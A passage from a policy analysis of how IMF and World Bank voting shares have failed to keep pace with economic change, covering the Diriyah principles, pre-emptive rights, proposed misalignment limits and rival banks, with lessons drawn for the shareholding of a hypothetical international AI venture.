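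The ministers endorsed the resulting Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026. Under the principles, reform should be gradual and widely acceptable (IMF, 2026). Quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, while avoiding "excessive change" for any member in a single review. The principles don't define excessive change, give a formula or set a date. Governments that want a larger share can cite the aim of reducing representation gaps, but governments that want to keep their share can cite almost all the other provisions.

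The IMFC, the ministers' committee, called the principles a significant collective achievement. That may be fair, because the United States and China both had to accept them. But under the principles, members should carry out agreed reforms promptly, and the Bretton Woods Project (2026) noted that the United States still hadn't ratified the 2023 increase.

That increase can't take effect without American consent. According to Lawder and Shalal, Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026. Some Republicans thought it favoured China, because members had agreed to revisit the distribution of quotas later. The administration asked for it again in its next budget. The Bretton Woods Committee's *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* describes the request as an exchange of assets that keeps American leadership at the IMF and, according to the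 Treasury, costs the budget nothing. An amendment drafted in June, available on the House Rules Committee (2026) site, would also authorise the increase.

In May the IMF (2026) gave members another six months to consent. Ministers meeting in Bangkok in October again urged the remaining members to do so, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*, which carries a statement from China's central bank. They also called for progress under the Diriyah principles on the 17th review, which is due to end in 2028. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a new formula, a timetable and a roadmap. The American treasury secretary said the IMF already had enough resources, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

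So an increase that changes no member's percentage had still not taken effect almost three years after members agreed to it. An economy growing at 20% a year would grow by 73% in three years. If an AI venture needed national parliaments to approve changes to its shares, it would have trouble keeping up with growth that fast, even if every government wanted the change.

### The World Bank's formula and pre-emptive rights

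The World Bank's founding treaty gives every member a pre-emptive right to buy new shares in proportion to its existing holding. If all members use this right in full, no member's percentage changes, so a realignment depends on overrepresented members letting others buy part of their allotment. Issuing new shares also requires 75% of the votes.

In 2016 members agreed on the Bank's current formula, which gives 80% of the weight to GDP and 20% to contributions to the Bank's fund for poor countries. It measures GDP with the same mix of market exchange rates and purchasing power as the IMF's formula, and mostly counts contributions from the last three fundraising rounds. Developing countries wanted credit for the interest they had paid on the Bank's loans, but most shareholders refused. Members of an AI venture would probably have the same argument about crediting countries for the fees they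 pay to use its models.

*How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) gives the voting shares before and after the two realignments.

| Member | Before 2008 | Change by 2010 (points) | Change from 2010 to 2018 (points) | After the 2018 reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.34% | −0.36 | −0.11 | 15.87% |
| Japan | 7.84% | −0.95 | −0.06 | 6.83% |
| China | 2.78% | +1.67 | +1.26 | 5.71% |
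| Germany | 4.48% | −0.44 | +0.03 | 4.07% |
| France and the UK, each | 4.29% | −0.54 | −0.02 | 3.73% |
| India | 2.78% | +0.15 | 0.00 | 2.93% |
| All developing and transition countries | 42.60% | +4.59 | +0.21 | 47.40% |

China's share doubled, but the United States lost less than half a percentage point. In 2018 the Bank increased its shares by more than a fifth, yet developing countries' share of the votes rose only from 46.9% to 47.4%. More than half of that gain restored what they had lost since 2010, when some of them didn't buy the shares they were offered, often because their parliaments hadn't approved the purchase. In 2018 China took about 97% of the shares that other countries left unbought. If an AI venture offered unsold shares to whoever could pay, a leading country with a booming economy would probably buy most of them.

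The 2018 changes also went out of date quickly. According to the Development Committee's *2020 Shareholding Review* (2021), the changes narrowed the gap for 32 of the 44 underrepresented countries. By 2020, 30 of those countries had larger gaps than at the end of the 2018 review, and 28 had larger gaps than before it began. Some of this may reflect earlier growth that only showed up in newer GDP data.

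The 2020 review found that China held 6.0% of the shares, while the formula gave it 12.0%. Governors representing 50.8% of the votes wanted to close the review without any adjustment, and only 21.7% wanted more work on the options. Opponents of an adjustment argued that it was too soon because members were still buying the shares from 2018. In September 2025, 13% of those shares had still not been bought, according to the Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025).

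In the next review, directors looked at 17 simulations, including one that raised basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of the total. In April 2026 the Development Committee reported too little support for new shares or for an increase in basic votes, which would need 85% support. Low-income countries have only 2% of the votes. The committee recommended other ways of giving poor countries a voice, including a working group on low-income countries and five more places in a secondment programme. Another review is due in 2030.

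This result is unsurprising because the 45 underrepresented countries hold only 47.5% of the shares. Leaving basic votes aside, even if they all voted for change, they would need another 27.5 percentage points from countries that are overrepresented under the formula.

### Vestergaard and Wade's explanation

Vestergaard and Wade, who interviewed more than a dozen directors and staff of the Bank, blame the deadlock on geopolitics combined with pre-emptive rights. The United States doesn't want China to gain more than a little. Japan doesn't want China to overtake it, and one informant said Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea".

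Recalculating shares could take board seats away from large European shareholders. The Bank's five largest shareholders each appoint their own director, while most other countries share directors. France and Britain tied for fifth place in 2010, and the board let both keep their seats as a temporary measure. If shares followed economic weight, India would enter the top five and Germany would be the only European country to keep its own seat. An AI venture would have the same problem if it gave a board seat to each country whose share exceeded a threshold, which Forethought proposes setting at 1%, because a country could lose its seat after a small drop in ownership.

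Members also disagree about what they promised in 2010, when they committed to moving towards "equitable voting power". Underrepresented middle-income countries take this to mean that each country's share should match its economy, while rich countries take it to mean that developing countries as a group should approach half the votes. Vestergaard and Wade observe that the rich countries' interpretation lets them keep their majority indefinitely.

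Vestergaard and Wade propose replacing pre-emptive rights with misalignment limits, under which no country's share could differ from its formula share by more than 20% in either direction. Members would have until the 2030 review to comply. Large shareholders would also have to contribute to the fund for poor countries at least in proportion to their shares.

On the 2020 figures, China would have to hold at least 9.6% of the shares. Saudi Arabia holds 2.77% against a formula share of 1.12%, and could keep at most 1.35%. Very small members would lose most of their shares. Burundi, for example, holds nearly eight times its formula share, so it would need an exemption or the extra basic votes that Vestergaard and Wade also recommend.

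In the four-member venture, the limit would require A to hold at least 33.6% in year ten, just enough for a veto under a two-thirds rule. A's share would then have moved about half as far as under the plain GDP key. By year twenty A would need at least 49%. A misalignment limit is therefore much better for a fast-growing leader than a ceiling, and better for the other members than full recomputation.

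It would also take a treaty amendment, which the United States can block. Vestergaard and Wade suggest a bargain in which China pays more and the United States pays less but keeps both its veto and its choice of the Bank's president. They don't claim this is likely.

### Competition and voting rules

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues more generally that international bodies adjust more readily when dissatisfied members have good alternatives. The alternatives are poor if a rival body would be expensive to set up, or if the service is worth much more when nearly every country uses the same provider. Members that benefit from the old terms can then refuse to change them.

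Lipscy tested this by comparing the IMF and the World Bank, which have similar origins and members. Emergency lending works best with a very large common pool of money, so the IMF has few competitors. The World Bank has more, because many governments and regional banks can lend for roads and power stations. He found that shares at the Bank followed economic change more closely than shares at the IMF. Japan became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in the 1980s but didn't reach second place at the IMF, tied with Germany, until the early 1990s.

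More recent events give this theory mixed support. The Bank realigned its shares in 2018 and the IMF didn't, as Lipscy would expect. But the Bank then refused to adjust them in 2021 and 2026, when it had more competition than ever.

The two bodies' voting rules also differ, which complicates the comparison. The United States can block new shares alone at the IMF, but at the Bank it needs allies. Japan and any one of Germany, France or Britain would be enough. A difference in flexibility could therefore come partly from the majorities each body requires rather than from competition.

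Formal rules seem to matter a great deal in whether shares change. The European Central Bank recalculates its members' shares automatically, and has done so on schedule for more than 25 years without competition from a rival central bank. The IMF and the World Bank require members to approve each change, and both have often left shares unchanged.

The need for money also affects whether shares change. The 2010 and 2018 realignments all came with capital increases, when existing members wanted something from those whose shares would rise. But needing money isn't enough to change shares, since IMF members agreed in 2023 to put in more money in the old proportions.

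Over a longer period, the founding percentages have changed a lot. The United States began with roughly a third of the votes in both the IMF and the World Bank and now has about 16% in each, partly because so many countries have joined. It has kept its veto over the most important decisions because members raised the majority required for them from 80% to 85% when its share approached 20%, at the IMF in the 1970s and at the World Bank in the 1980s. States drafting an AI treaty should probably worry as much about who can change the voting thresholds as about the shares.

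### Did blocked reform create rival banks?

Governments agreed to create two development banks while Congress was holding up the IMF's 2010 reform. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank in 2014. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which began work in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany.

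Frustration with the delay at the IMF clearly contributed to the creation of both new banks. The five governments complained about the delay at the summit where they founded the New Development Bank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, later blamed Congress for pushing China into launching the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

But both banks finance infrastructure, so they compete with the World Bank, which had already raised China's votes in 2010. Blocked reform doesn't fully explain their creation, since it should have produced a serious rival to the IMF first. The five governments did set up a joint fund for financial emergencies, but a member can draw only 30% of its allowance unless it also has an IMF programme. This fits Lipscy's theory well, since rivals appeared where they were easy to build rather than where members had the most complaints.

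China also wanted to invest its huge foreign reserves, find work abroad for its construction companies and gain more influence in Asia. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank it took about 26% of the votes, enough to block decisions that need 75%. But at the New Development Bank it accepted 20%, the same as each of the other four founders, although its economy was larger than theirs combined. A rising state may care more about having a body it helped to design than about owning a share in proportion to its GDP.

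Competition from the new banks may have helped bring about changes in shares at the IMF and the World Bank. Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015, nine months after Britain and other American allies decided to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and China's share of World Bank votes rose by another 1.26 percentage points in 2018. The timing suggests a link, but China's growth and the World Bank's need for capital could explain the 2018 gain equally well. Any pressure from the new banks hasn't been enough to shift shares further since then.

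### The creditors' reply

Defenders of the existing shares reply that lenders should control a bank. One director from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" The World Bank borrows cheaply because rich governments back it. If its borrowers could outvote those governments, they might choose easier terms for themselves, and the Bank's credit rating could suffer.

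Stable shares may also have kept the United States, the largest creditor, from leaving. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 called for it to quit both the IMF and the World Bank, though Vestergaard and Wade think this was probably a threat intended to win concessions. The United States has stayed, and in October 2026 its treasury secretary repeated its commitment to an IMF based on quotas. It is unclear whether it would have stayed if China had held 12% of the World Bank.

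This is a reasonable case for keeping borrowers in a minority, but a weak case for keeping China at half its formula share, since China is rich enough to be a major creditor. Stable shares haven't secured much commitment either. The United States still hadn't approved an IMF increase that preserved its percentage and its veto. At the World Bank, large shareholders keep their votes even if they give little to the fund for poor countries, which is why Vestergaard and Wade call shareholding "a free lunch".

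An AI venture would need to decide who its creditors are. If A pays for most of the training runs and D only uses the models, the argument favours A. If D gave up its own AI development in return for equity, D has also contributed, though the accounts don't show it.

### When the rising state already leads

At the IMF and the World Bank, rich founders resisted giving larger shares to poorer states that were catching up. In an AI venture, the rising state might be the one that already leads, and its partners would be resisting an increase in its share.

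B and C would have some of the same tools. If A held 25% of the venture and a change in shares needed 85% of the votes, B or C could block any increase in A's share, just as the United States can at the IMF. But A could do more in response than China could. When China built another development bank, the World Bank kept lending and China remained a member. If A left an AI venture, it might take the best engineers, much of the computing power and perhaps the models. The others would then have a strong reason to give A what it wanted, even though they could veto it.

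Lipscy's theory also suggests that the long deadlock at the IMF is poor evidence that founding shares would protect weaker members from an AI leader. If a venture had a monopoly on advanced AI, its weaker members would have almost no alternatives to it, so they would find it hard to change terms they disliked. The leader would have the best alternative and so the best chance of renegotiating.

A founder that starts with a veto and then pulls ahead would be in an even stronger position. Suppose a leader holds 52%, as the United States would under Forethought's plan, and recalculating shares is equally likely to raise its share to 62% or cut it to 42%. Its average share would then be 52%. But if the leader could veto any cut and obtain the increase by threatening to leave, it would end up with either 52% or 62%, an average of 57%. Requiring a large majority for every change could therefore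 let the leader's share rise but not fall.

With an automatic key, the leader could no longer veto a cut, but it could still leave. Physical safeguards that make leaving less attractive would help reduce that risk.

AI might also favour countries other than the present leader. In Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that technology leaders in the United States, China, India and other parts of Asia were receiving large upgrades to their growth, while economies hit by conflict and inflation were falling back. If that pattern lasted, a worldwide venture could face both kinds of pressure at once. India would ask for a larger share as a poorer country catching up, while the United States could demand one by threatening to leave.
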